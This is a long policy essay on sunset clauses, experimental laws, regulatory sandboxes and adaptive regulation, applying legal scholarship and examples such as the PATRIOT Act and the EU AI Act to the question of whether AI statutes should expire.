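# Temporary Legislation and Adaptive Regulation as a Basis for AI Sunset Clauses

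## Why laws on fast-moving technology are given expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a law, a rule or an agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Most statutes have no such date and stay in force until the legislature repeals them. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) treats the difference as a default rule. If nobody acts, a permanent statute continues and a temporary one ends. Gersen uses the term "temporary legislation" for any statute that limits its own duration. Such a statute is otherwise like a permanent one, in that it binds people fully while it lasts and the legislature may repeal it early or extend it.

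The default matters because passing any bill is difficult. In the United States, a bill needs both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. A permanent statute stays in force unless its opponents can pass a repeal, while a temporary one lapses unless its supporters can pass it again, in a vote called renewal or reauthorization. During a debate on import duties in the First Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued that without an end date, the president or a single house could block repeal. Some clauses, called conditional sunsets, also make continuation depend on an evaluation of how the law has worked.

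A sunrise clause delays a law's start until stated conditions hold, such as a regulator's readiness to enforce it. Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, thinks one might have helped in California, where the state's new privacy agency missed its statutory deadlines for writing rules and a court postponed their effect. Retrospective review assesses a rule's actual effects after it has taken force, without setting the rule to expire. Its results have varied a good deal. Frazier reports that nine US federal agencies analyzed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few, while a later study of 22 agencies found that they revised, clarified or removed text in 90 percent of cases.

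Most of what follows draws on four bodies of legal scholarship. Gersen compares the burdens that temporary and permanent statutes place on a legislature and what each allows it to learn. Sofia Ranchordás studies sunset clauses alongside experimental legislation, which tests rules for a limited time, usually on a small scale. Roberta Romano writes about financial laws passed in crises and how to make legislators revisit them. Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener work on adaptive regulation, which is designed from the start to be revised as evidence comes in.

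### From army funding to state agencies

The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit in Federalist 26, where Gersen finds two arguments. First, legislators would have to debate the need for a standing army "once at least in every two years" and vote on it publicly. Second, each debate would give the opposition an occasion to warn the country if the majority was going too far. Hamilton assumed that a coalition that must re-form every two years is harder to sustain than one that needs to win only once. Gersen calls this plausible but not obviously correct. Legislators may pass a temporary law more readily than a permanent one, or examine it less closely when it comes up for renewal, so an end date could make a bad policy last longer.

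The American founders disagreed about how widely to use expiry dates. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, since one generation has no right to bind the next. Madison, who had won an end date for the import duties, answered that nobody could say where one generation stopped, and that lobbying around each deadline would bring instability. Regulated firms still raise the concern about instability when they ask whether a law will exist next year.

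The word "sunset" became common in the 1970s, when reformers, including the campaign group Common Cause, applied expiry dates to regulatory agencies. The first state sunset law dates from 1976, and about half the states followed. These laws called for periodic reviews and aimed to close agencies and end regulations that were no longer needed. Enthusiasm faded quickly. Agencies spent heavily on preparing for reviews and legislative committees on conducting them, for benefits that looked uncertain or small. Gersen cites the judge and scholar Guido Calabresi, who thought the reviews had abolished only trivial regulations that legislatures would probably have repealed anyway. However, a study of Tennessee found that legislators did review agencies more. Congress debated a general sunset law but never passed one. The proposals included a 1979 bill from Senator Edward Kennedy with a year-by-year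 timetable for whole groups of agencies.

That record is evidence against reviewing everything on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone has reason to doubt it. It is less relevant to a single statute whose drafters already suspect that parts of it are wrong. Supporters of expiry dates describe laws on new technology this way.

### The pacing problem

In technology law, the worry is that legislators cannot foresee what they are regulating, whereas Hamilton worried about armies and the reformers of the 1970s about bureaucrats. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls this the pacing problem. He told ASU News in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". In 2011 he had described the problem as two trends that happen to coincide, with technologies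 developing faster and faster while legislatures, agencies and courts keep to their old speed or slow down.

The trends have separate causes. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) calls the legal trend "ossification". US agencies must satisfy so many analytical requirements, and expect so many lawsuits, that their lawyers draft rules with imagined litigation in mind and agencies come to avoid rulemaking. These pressures don't depend on how fast a technology changes, so they would delay a rule on elevators as surely as a rule on chatbots.

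Dickinson also shows what happens when a statute doesn't keep up with the technology it regulates. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to target people who broke into government and similarly sensitive computers. A 1996 amendment extended it to practically any computer connected to the internet. As computers became common at work, the ban on "exceeding authorized access" could be read to cover an employee who checked personal email on the job. The Supreme Court rejected that broad reading in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, after lower courts had disagreed for years. An expiry date would have returned the wording to Congress before then, though Congress might have renewed it unchanged.

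METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that consist largely of software work. Three years is a realistic term for an AI law, since a bipartisan House draft would preempt state AI laws for that long, meaning federal law would displace them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would double ten times in three years, reaching 1,024 times its starting value.

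This arithmetic assumes that the pace will hold, and nobody knows whether it will. The rate seems to be a fairly solid description of the recent past. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A 10 percent change would still put the three-year multiple anywhere between roughly 550 and 2,200. The horizons are less certain than the doubling time, and the reanalysis left one possible bias in the doubling time untested. A longer time horizon also does not mean a proportionate increase in danger or in the need for new rules. The figure supports the narrower claim that a statute describing AI systems by what they can do today will probably describe them badly before a three-year term ends.

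The case for expiry dates is weaker if legislatures are slow, because a sunset clause requires them to act again by a deadline. If they miss it, the law ends whether or not it was working.

### The argument reaches AI

Mark Fenwick, Wulf Kaal and Erik Vermeulen described the lawmaker's dilemma in "Regulation Tomorrow" (2017), an article on technology law in general. As Dickinson reports it, the pacing problem forces lawmakers to choose between reckless action, meaning regulation without enough facts, and paralysis. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* applies the pacing problem to "transformative" AI, meaning systems powerful enough to remake a society. Dickinson and Frazier make the fullest case for expiry dates in AI law in their essay *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (September 2025).

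Dickinson and Frazier think legislators err far more often by acting rashly than by waiting. They call statutes "sticky" because firms rearrange their business around them, a compliance industry develops an interest in keeping them, and inertia makes them harder to remove. Their main AI example is the computing threshold. California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act both tied some duties to the amount of computation used to train a model, aiming to cover only the very largest models. Dickinson and Frazier expect many more models to cross such thresholds than the drafters intended, and they doubt that computation tracks the harms in question.

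If legislators insist on a statute, the essay recommends all three devices defined above. A sunset clause "flips the burden of proof", so a documentation or audit requirement would lapse unless it was shown to reduce risk. A sunrise clause would delay a requirement, such as a duty to publish information about a model, until the agency employed people able to evaluate it. The statute should also specify in advance who will conduct the retrospective review, what measures they will use, and which findings will lead to revision or repeal.

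The claim about the burden of proof is too strong. An end date forces legislators to vote on renewal, but they can renew the law without any evidence. Frazier concedes in his essay that sponsors may win over opponents by promising a faithful review, only for the political climate to change, the evaluation to omit something critical, and the temporary law to become permanent. He adds that a vague sunset clause leaves firms unsure how much to adapt to a law that may soon expire. He proposes clear criteria and independent evaluators, perhaps from university AI law centers, which makes the quality of the review more important than the date.

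Dickinson and Frazier would rather rely on the common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case, than on expiring statutes. They expect American legislators not to write such statutes, because doing so means paying for evaluators and admitting mistakes, while voters reward visible action. In defamation cases, courts already decide whether someone culpably released a damaging falsehood, and they can decide the same about a company whose language model produced one. They can apply product liability and negligence law to an accident caused by an autonomous system. Standards such as "reasonable care" need no redrafting when the technology changes, and each lawsuit reveals facts that no legislature had beforehand. Temporary statutes would fill particular gaps, including those left by novel, systemic risks.

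The essay grants that courts are sometimes slow but argues that slowness is better than locking in a mistake. That reply is fair where injuries are modest and a court can compensate for them afterwards, but much weaker where the harm is too large or widespread for damages to repair. *Van Buren* is also awkward for the essay's argument, because the Supreme Court first took up the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in that case, 35 years after the Act's passage. Although the case concerned the reading of a statute rather than judge-made law, a common-law question can go undecided just as long before the right dispute arises.

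### What the EU did when ChatGPT arrived

The EU's AI Act is the usual example cited for the claim that AI legislation is already out of date when it arrives. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) disputes that reading. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which pressed for the rules he defends, so he is not a neutral observer, but his chronology is specific enough to check.

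The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but did not address general-purpose models that could have thousands of uses. The institute and others pointed out this gap that August. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council of member states, suggested treating such systems separately, and France continued work on the question in 2022. By late 2022, about when ChatGPT appeared, the member states had agreed to put some duties on providers. The European Parliament proposed a tiered regime in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final version that December, with basic duties for all providers and stricter ones for models that pose systemic risk.

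Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, treats the same late-added chapter as proof that prediction fails. The two accounts are compatible. The drafters of 2021 did not foresee the developments that followed, but they could revise the text because it was still a bill. If the Act had passed in its first form, closing the gap would have required a new law. The episode is therefore good evidence that lawmakers can respond to unexpected developments during a long negotiation, but much weaker evidence that an enacted statute can accommodate them.

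On that second matter, Uuk points to the parts of the Act that can change without new legislation. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out detailed expectations for general-purpose models, and a new AI Office with more than 125 staff oversees them. The Act's duties for these models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Uuk accepts that only enforcement will show whether the design works.

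Schrepel is less hopeful. He compared eight EU digital laws against fourteen criteria of adaptiveness and found that in all eight only the Commission can start a revision. The AI Act lists technological breakthroughs among the grounds for revision, but provides only that the Commission "may" propose one. Reviews of the Act's governance come every four years, long enough for thirteen of METR's doublings at the present rate. An expiry date has an advantage over a review clause here because it takes effect without anyone having to decide that the time has come, but the protections lapse if the legislature cannot agree.

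### Who cites whom

Little of this AI writing visibly draws on the four bodies of scholarship. Dickinson and Frazier name none of them in their text, although Ranchordás had already recommended sunset and sunrise clauses for disruptive innovation. On retrospective review, Frazier names the economist Joseph Aldy instead. Dickinson's notes on the pacing problem cite Marchant's 2011 chapter and "Regulation Tomorrow", but none of the four. Uuk and Schrepel both use the term "adaptive regulation" without mentioning Bennear or Wiener.

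There is at least one direct connection. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), published by George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies, including AI, and its opening notes cite Marchant and an earlier article by Wiener. Elsewhere the arguments are similar. Dickinson and Frazier's reversed burden of proof is close to Gersen's default rule, but their essay omits his doubt about whether legislators examine a law closely when it comes up for renewal.

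## Deciding whether a law should be temporary

A drafter has to decide whether a law should have an end date before choosing one. Gersen's article presents a theory of how legislatures behave, but drafters can also use it as a test of cost, information and political power before they start drafting.

### Costs

Suppose a law brings a group a benefit worth v each year, and the group values a benefit one year away at a fraction δ (the discount factor) of the same benefit today. A permanent law that nobody repeals is worth v + δv + δ²v + … = v/(1−δ). A law that lapses for good after k years is worth v(1−δ^k)/(1−δ). With v = 10, δ = 0.9 and k = 3, the permanent law is worth 100 and the three-year law 27.1. Interest groups should therefore offer legislators less for a temporary law.

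In practice, as Gersen points out, legislatures repeal some permanent laws and renew many temporary ones. This can close or reverse the gap. With the same numbers, a three-year law is worth 78.8 if the legislature renews it nine times out of ten, while a permanent law with a 5 percent chance of repeal each year is worth 69.

Gersen separates the effort supporters spend enacting a law from the effort they spend maintaining it by fending off repeal and amendment in later years. A temporary law may not take more effort overall than a permanent one, even though it must be passed more than once, because an end date can soften the opposition. In an invented example, passing a permanent law takes 100 units of effort, while a three-year version takes 60 now and another 60 in year three. At δ = 0.9, the renewal counts as 43.7 today, which brings the temporary law to 103.7, slightly more than the permanent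 one before counting the effort of maintaining either.

But opponents have a reason to attack a permanent law every year, while with a three-year law they can save their effort for blocking the renewal. If supporters must spend 5 a year defending the permanent law in years one to three, its total rises to 112.2, above the temporary law's total.

That comparison stops at the first renewal. If supporters had to pay 60 every third year forever, the temporary law would cost 221.4, against 145 for a permanent law that they defended at 5 a year forever. The saving on defense also largely disappears if the term is long, because Gersen expects both sides to treat a ten-year law at first as if it were permanent. He concludes that neither form is inherently more expensive. However, a temporary law reliably shifts part of the cost to the legislature sitting when it expires.

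### What a second vote can teach

Cost rarely determines whether a law should be temporary, so the choice depends more on information. Gersen sees three benefits in making legislators decide twice, and each depends on a condition that a drafter can check.

One benefit of making a law temporary is that mistakes are less likely to last. When the law comes up for renewal, legislators know at least as much as they did when they passed it, and usually more. This helps if the original decision had a good chance of being wrong and evidence can show that it was. A computing threshold meant to identify dangerous AI models meets both conditions. How much privacy people should give up for security is mostly a matter of preference, and more data may not bring anyone closer to agreement. If legislators probably got the law right the first time, they learn little from a second vote, and opponents get an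 easy chance to end the law.

A temporary law also gives overreaction time to fade. People tend to judge a risk by how easily they can recall an example, so a recent and vivid disaster can create demand for more regulation than the danger warrants. Romano has a similar worry about financial laws. Gersen doubts that politicians can resist such pressure and does not think they always should. A temporary law lets them respond without yet making a lasting commitment. It doesn't correct anyone's beliefs, so it helps only if the alarm is exaggerated and likely to subside. Gersen concedes that the public may have worried too little before the disaster. In that case the new alarm is a correction, and an end date could remove the protection just as people stop paying attention.

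Finally, repeated dealings with the legislature can reward honest lobbying. Companies often know things about their products that legislators do not. A company that must return in three years to seek or oppose a renewal has more to lose from misleading testimony. The effect should be greatest where the company would otherwise deal with the legislature only once. A firm with full-time lobbyists already comes back every session, so an end date gives it little extra reason to be honest. Gersen compares this to venture capital, where investors release money in stages and can stop between stages, but notes that investors can set clearer milestones than legislators.

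Gersen cautions that legislators may ignore what they learn. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it barely affected hiring. But it let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992, and it made extensive changes to the Superfund program for cleaning up toxic waste when it renewed the program in 1986. For other programs, it changed only the end date. Gersen had no systematic data on renewals, and he claims only that their quality varies from law to law and from one renewal of the same law to the next.

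The other caveat is that the people a law regulates may behave differently if they expect it to lapse, which makes it a poor test of a permanent law. Taxpayers rush to use a temporary tax break, so it looks more effective than it is and legislators extend it. When a temporary duty is costly, firms do the minimum, and legislators drop the duty because it looks less effective than it could be.

A duty to audit AI models shows how this could happen. Suppose a developer can build its own testing system for $9 million and run it for $1 million a year, or pay an outside firm $3 million a year for a more superficial audit. Over three years the system costs $12 million and the firm $9 million, so a developer that expects the duty to end after three years will hire the firm. Over ten years the system costs $19 million and the firm $30 million, so the same developer would build the system if the duty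 were permanent. When the duty comes up for renewal, legislators will see audits that cost $3 million a year and find little. They may then end a duty that would have been cheaper and more useful if developers had expected it to last.

With these figures, the system becomes the better choice after four and a half years, so a five-year term would give a different result from a three-year one. A drafter can also rely on evidence that does not depend on how much the firms invest. Gersen thinks temporary laws are most informative when outside research can mature while they are in force. Here, that research could be independent studies of whether audits detect dangerous behavior in models.

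### Control of the agenda

Gersen suspects that politics explains the use of temporary laws better than information does. A majority that passes a temporary law sets part of a later Congress's agenda. He cites a 1992 study in which expiring statutes significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 percent of congressional committee chairs. But the majority also takes a risk, because its successors can rewrite the law at renewal or let it expire.

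Temporary laws also strengthen Congress against the agencies that carry them out, since an agency that strays from what Congress wanted will soon face Congress again. Gersen therefore expects more temporary laws when different parties hold Congress and the presidency. He expects majorities that fear losing power soon to prefer permanent laws, which protect their policies better.

For AI laws, the risk of a sunset clause depends on who wants the law. A three-year clause in a statute that imposes duties on developers would favor the developers, who could escape those duties by blocking one renewal bill. The same clause in a statute that preempts state AI laws would favor their critics, because developers who prefer a single federal rule would have to win the renewal, and the states would regain their powers if Congress did nothing.

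### The laws passed after September 11

Gersen applied his theory to the laws that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. Early estimates put the insured losses at $30 billion to $60 billion. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, announced they would stop covering terrorism. In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which had the federal government share insurers' losses from future attacks for three years. Nobody could estimate well how likely another attack was or how much damage it would do, so the conditions for a temporary law seemed to hold. After three years Congress would at least know the full cost of the 2001 attacks.

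The results were mixed. The Act took about fifteen months to pass, and by then the private market had partly recovered. Ordinary legislative delay had already provided much of the cooling-off period that an end date offers. By contrast, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks. That law expanded the government's powers to investigate suspected terrorists and set about half of those powers to expire at the end of 2005. A legislature can evidently act while alarm is at its height, and an end date is more useful when it does.

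Gersen's theory did worst in predicting that interest groups would lobby more honestly over a temporary law. Insurers testified that terrorism was uniquely uninsurable and that private markets could handle natural disasters. But those markets had needed government help with natural disasters for decades, and insurance interests had sought a similar federal program for natural disasters in each of the three previous Congresses. The prospect of returning in three years did not make the witnesses more candid, which Gersen calls "something of an embarrassment" for that part of his theory. He also suspects that insurers' behavior under a temporary program revealed little about how they would act under a permanent one.

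In 2005 Congress renewed the insurance program with a new end date and raised the level of losses at which federal help began. It renewed most of the expiring PATRIOT Act powers in March 2006, after an intense debate and a three-month extension, but it had let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004. These cases show that renewal is not always a formality. They are weaker evidence that legislators learn, because a fierce debate can end in a vote that new facts did not influence. Gersen still recommends a presumption in favor of temporary laws for newly recognized risks.

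### The case for permanent laws

Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues for the opposite presumption. She agrees with Gersen that theory alone cannot show which form costs more, but she doubts that end dates give legislators much information or flexibility. Congress can always amend a permanent law when the evidence changes. For example, in 1993 it wrote into statute a ban on HIV-positive foreigners entering the country, and in 2008 it lifted the ban in line with the scientific consensus. This example only partly supports her argument, because the correction took fifteen years.

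Her objection to the argument about overreaction is more damaging, which is that people also underreact. They discount evidence against what they already believe, tolerate risks they have grown used to, and care more about an immediate loss than a future one. Lawmakers fought for decades to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes. If the public worries too little about a risk from AI, protection may already be weak, and an end date would weaken it further. A drafter therefore needs to judge whether the public worries too much or too little before using this argument, and for AI that is disputed.

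Kysar also thinks repeated dealings can bring legislators under a lobby's influence as easily as they make the lobby honest. Her main evidence is the "extenders", a group of temporary tax breaks that Congress keeps renewing. By one count from 2003, only one had expired in 25 years. Congress had renewed the tax credit for research and development for about three decades, typically a year at a time. One member of Congress, asked why the breaks were not permanent, replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" The repeated renewals help lobbyists keep their clients and legislators keep their donors.

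The evidence from tax extenders applies to some AI laws more than others. Federal budget rules make a temporary tax cut look cheaper than a permanent one, so Congress has a reason to use end dates that is unrelated to learning. That reason would be weak for a duty to audit AI models, which would cost the government little. The extenders also benefit well-organized groups that press for renewal, while firms subject to an audit duty would press for it to lapse. A law that favors developers, such as a preemption statute, is a closer parallel because they could press Congress to keep renewing it.

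Two of her other points apply to any temporary law. To choose a good end date, legislators must predict when a law will stop being useful, but they often adopt an end date because they cannot predict that. Businesses also have to plan without knowing whether the law will be extended. General Electric warned investors in its 2007 annual report that a valuable tax provision might expire, even though Congress had extended it on all four previous occasions.

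The two scholars disagree less than their presumptions suggest. Kysar would relax hers in emergencies and for laws that Congress intends as experiments. She reasons that an emergency suggests a natural end date, and that the interest groups it brought together may disperse afterwards. AI regulation usually lacks both features, because the technology and its developers will still be there in three years. So her exception for emergencies would cover few AI laws, but her exception for experiments could cover a law designed to test a rule, which Gersen could also support. They would disagree about a law that expires merely because its drafters were unsure of it, with no plan for learning more.

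### Whether an end date wins support

The earlier example assumed that an end date cuts the effort of passing a law from 100 to 60. End dates are commonly thought to help opponents compromise, and figures from Congress seem to support this. In Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel's random sample of 1,025 bills introduced between 2007 and 2009, about 13 percent of the bills with sunset clauses became law, compared with 5 percent of those without. End dates may not have caused this difference, because routine bills may be more likely both to have them and to pass. Fagan and Bilgel also estimated that a sunset clause raises a bill's chance of passing by about 60 percent if the bill has no other time limit, but their model assumes that end dates make bills easier to enact, which is the point in question.

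In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) tested the idea directly by randomly assigning 1,639 US adults to read about a proposed law with no end date, a standard sunset clause, or a conditional sunset clause that depended on an evaluation of the law. The law addressed either drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. It had a liberal, conservative or neutral slant, which made eighteen versions. Participants then rated their support for the law.

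Sunset clauses raised support for conservative laws but not for liberal ones, and did not raise support overall. Liberals became more willing to back a conservative law if it had either kind of sunset clause. They also thought better of its sponsors' intentions and had more faith that a future Congress would change the law if it failed. Conservatives thought slightly better of a liberal law's sponsors but did not support the law more. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect, a willingness to compromise that the other side does not return. They warn that if legislators behave the same way, frequent use of sunset clauses could shift the law in a conservative direction over time.

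That assumption is very uncertain, because the participants were members of the public, who cannot trade votes or bargain over the text as legislators do, and neither topic involved technology. Underhill and Ayres also acknowledge that politics at the time of the survey, the fall of 2019, may have shaped the answers. They did not test whether legislators learn anything by the time of renewal, so their results neither support nor weaken Gersen's argument about information.

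If an end date wins over no opponents, the three-year law in the example takes 100 units of effort to pass and another 100 to renew. After discounting, the total is 172.9 units, compared with 112.2 for the permanent law. A drafter who wants a sunset clause mainly as a concession should first find out which opponents would change their votes in return.

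## Choosing between expiry, experiment and scheduled revision

A drafter who wants a law to respond to new evidence can set it to expire, apply it first to some people as a test, or keep it in force while a regulator revises it on a schedule. These options produce different evidence and leave different rules in place if nobody acts.

### Ending a rule and testing one

A sunset clause ends a rule for everyone on the same date. An experimental law is also temporary, but it is passed to answer a question, so Ranchordás and van Klink's *Editorial* (2022) for a journal issue on the subject includes a final evaluation in the definition.

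Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, imagines a law that lets drivers exceed the speed limit by 20 km/h at weekends on certain highways. Officials would compare traffic flow and air quality there with those on other highways over the same period. If the whole country raised its limit under a sunset clause, they could compare only conditions before and after the change, and a shift in fuel prices might explain the difference.

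A government can set up such a test in two ways. Under "derogation", a statute allows a regulator to suspend particular rules for one group or region while they still apply to everyone else. Under "devolution", a central government lets local governments each try their own rules within a common framework. The American states' various AI laws don't amount to an experiment in Ranchordás's sense, even though they seem to fit Justice Louis Brandeis's 1932 comparison of the states to laboratories. Nobody has set the states a common question or measure of success.

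In *The Innovation State* (2015), Ranchordás advises regulators who are unsure which rules are best to experiment in favor of innovation, except when the uncertainty is about risks to public health or safety. That exception covers much of the dispute about AI. Her advice would apply to a disagreement over how often auditors should visit a developer, but not to one over whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

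### What a valid experiment needs

Ranchordás wants the hypothesis written down before the experiment begins, including the rule being tested and the effects evaluators will measure. She does not expect the rigor of a clinical trial, but the experiment should cover a limited, representative group and compare it with a similar group over the same period, with people or firms assigned at random if possible. Its legal basis should specify who will evaluate the results, by what criteria and from what data, and what would justify stopping early.

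Her advice on recruitment is hard to apply in full, because she recommends both random assignment and voluntary participation. Firms that volunteer for an audit trial are probably more confident in their products than firms that stay away. A regulator could randomly assign the volunteers, but the result would hold only for the kind of firm that volunteers.

Real experiments often fall well short of this. In 2019 the French Council of State, which advises the government and is the highest administrative court, reviewed two decades of experiments. It found contradictory aims, badly designed samples and measures that authorities extended before anyone had evaluated them. Some experiments served only to support decisions officials had already made.

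These faults can also make an experiment unlawful. European courts and scholars long doubted whether a legislature may experiment on citizens at all, because an experiment unsettles the rules and treats similar people differently. Ranchordás argued in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015) that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society. People must still be able to tell how long the experiment will last, how it will end and what their own legal position is. The requirement of equal treatment is stricter, since any difference in treatment must be necessary for the experiment and proportionate to its expected benefits. An experiment designed too badly for anyone to learn from it has no such benefits to justify the unequal treatment.

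Dutch universities normally employ their PhD candidates, but an experiment let them offer scholarships instead, in the hope of creating more places and letting candidates design their own projects. Only the University of Groningen, where Ranchordás then taught, joined. Its scholarship students had less favorable terms than their employed colleagues. With one self-selected university and few controls, nobody could tell whether the scholarships had caused any change in results.

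The label "experiment" can also mislead. A 2012 Dutch law labelled an experiment was in substance a temporary law, because it freed dental prices across the whole country at once and left no comparison group. Political pressure ended it early.

### The EU's AI sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator supervises selected firms while they test new products. The regulator may relax some rules for them or only advise them on how to comply. The UK's financial regulator set up the first sandboxes, which ran from 2015 to 2020. Ranchordás treats sandboxes as narrower than experimental regulation. An experimental regulation changes the law for a representative part of the population under a statute written for that purpose, whereas a sandbox mostly changes how a regulator enforces existing law against a few firms.

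The EU's AI Act originally required every member state to establish at least one AI sandbox by August 2026. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues report in *MARLA* (2026) that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the deadline to August 2, 2027. Schrepel notes in *Adaptive Regulation* (2026) that the Act lists "evidence-based regulatory learning" as one aim of the sandboxes and requires national authorities to report on them every year. A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will not have a full year of results until August 2028. If renewal will depend on an experiment, the law's term should therefore run from the day the experiment starts.

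Experience in finance gives little reason to expect that regulators will learn from sandboxes automatically. Buscemi and colleagues cite a 2025 review of a decade of financial sandboxes, which found limited evidence that benefits to participating firms improved the wider regulatory system. They conclude that regulators must set objectives in advance, keep negative results, report in comparable forms and have a way for findings to change the rules. One co-author works at the European AI Office, which helps to run the AI Act, so this caution does not come from an opponent of sandboxes.

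Sandboxes also raise the problem of equal treatment. France's financial regulator has complained that an innovative firm outside a sandbox must obey the full rules while it competes with similar firms inside. The AI Act gives its sandboxes an explicit legal basis, but that does not make the selection of firms fair. The Commission's 2021 proposal presented the sandboxes as help for small and medium-sized companies, so regulators may learn little from them about the developers of the largest models.

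### Revising a rule while it stays in force

Bennear and Wiener, in *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, define adaptive regulation as a process that uses data collection and analysis to allow learning and policy changes over time. An agency that regulates only once does most of its analysis before the rule takes effect, when it knows least about how the rule will work. Bennear and Wiener think one-time regulation is poorly suited to fast-changing technologies with uncertain effects, because the balance between a rule's benefits and costs changes too. Adaptive regulation is one answer to the pacing problem, and it does not require the rule to lapse.

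Adaptive rules differ in whether an official has to act to change them. In "planned" adaptive regulation, a rule changes only when the regulator decides to change it. US air quality standards work this way. The law requires a review every five years, mainly of the science. The standards for ozone, fine particles, sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides have changed the most.

In "intrinsic" adaptive regulation, the rule adjusts without further decision by the regulator. One example is the permit reserve in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market among states in the northeastern US. When the permit price reaches a set level, the market releases extra permits.

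Automatic adjustment is faster, but a regulator can change more of the rule. The permit reserve works because everyone can see the price and its designers knew beforehand how they wanted to respond to a high price. Bennear and Wiener's decision tree starts with whether a rule's net benefits are likely to change considerably. If not, an ordinary rule will do. If so, the choice between automatic adjustment and adjustment by a regulator depends on whether regulators already have enough data to set thresholds, and on the politics of changing the rule later. A hybrid can adjust some parts automatically and leave the rest to the regulator.

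Scheduled reviews and automatic triggers can both fail. A five-year review can leave an outdated rule in place because institutions prefer stability to revision, as The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) warns. An automatic trigger avoids that delay, but it can keep adjusting the wrong thing. For example, if a law raised its computing threshold each year to match the largest models, it would keep covering those models but miss a smaller, more efficient one with the same dangerous abilities.

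*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends its default because regulators often have little information about an emerging technology at first, and the technology often keeps changing. The paper calls for additional measures because such technologies may also bring extreme risks or opportunities, and because people may react to the regulation itself, for example by evading it or turning against it.

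For extreme risks, the paper advises regulators to specify the outcome they fear and use scenarios to plan for it. Periodic review is poorly suited to such risks because it relies on experience, and a catastrophe may come before the first review. The absence of accidents is also ambiguous evidence, since it could mean that an audit duty is preventing disasters or that the danger was never real. Drafters should therefore not make such a duty's renewal or repeal depend on accident figures.

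The paper recommends trying to prevent reactions to a rule while also preparing to cope with them. If a statute covers models above a computing threshold, some developers may train theirs just below it. A ban on deliberate evasion would aim to prevent this, and a duty to report serious incidents with models of any size would help regulators cope with evasion they failed to stop.

### Matching the reviewer to the goal

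Every US president since the 1970s has called for retrospective review of regulations, but progress has been slow. *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* (Bennear and Wiener, 2021) attributes this partly to a mismatch between the goals of the reviews and the institutions that carry them out. The goal of a review can be to check whether a rule is still relevant, to improve it, or to learn something that will help with other rules.

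Each goal suggests a different reviewer. An agency that runs an audit program is well placed to improve it, because it holds the audit reports and knows where the procedure fails. An outside body should decide whether the program is still relevant, because the agency's own staff and budget depend on the answer. An office that sees many programs is more likely to find lessons for other rules, because it can compare what agencies predicted with what happened.

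If a statute simply orders "a review", the agency will probably conduct it and suggest improvements, even if the legislature wanted to know whether to keep the rule at all. Such a review would do little to help legislators decide on a renewal.

### Measuring adaptiveness

Schrepel contrasts adaptive rules with "future-proof" ones, which legislators word broadly in the hope that they will never need to change. He calls adaptive rules "future-responsive", meaning that they can change in an orderly way as conditions do. His fourteen criteria fall into four groups:

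- how regulators monitor a law's effects, including whether they receive data in real time and in a form that computers can process
- what prompts a revision, and whether a review is mandatory
- which parts can change, by what procedure, and whether the rules can become looser as well as stricter
- which institutions learn from the results, and who may start a revision

The AI Act does better on some of these criteria than most of the other seven EU laws in his comparison. The Commission must reassess the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year, and a board of national representatives may recommend changes to them. But the Act does not require a continuous flow of data to regulators. The Commission can amend many of the technical annexes itself, while changing the definition of an "AI system" takes new legislation.

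These criteria measure what a law permits, which may differ from what happens. The EU postponed its sandboxes by passing another law, which it could have done even if the original statute had no adaptive features. A high score may therefore show only that the drafters included many revision clauses.

Schrepel's remedies include more ways to start a review. Member states with at least 35 percent of the EU's population could demand one, and a review could also start when a measure such as the count of harmful incidents passes a set level. Other reviews would follow a schedule, perhaps every year for technical annexes and every five years for the core of a law. Each time, regulators would have to propose specific changes or justify making none. They could act sooner in an emergency. His numerical triggers start a review, whereas the carbon market's trigger changes the rule itself. Triggering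 a review is safer when drafters cannot tell in advance what the right change would be, but the outcome then depends on officials again.

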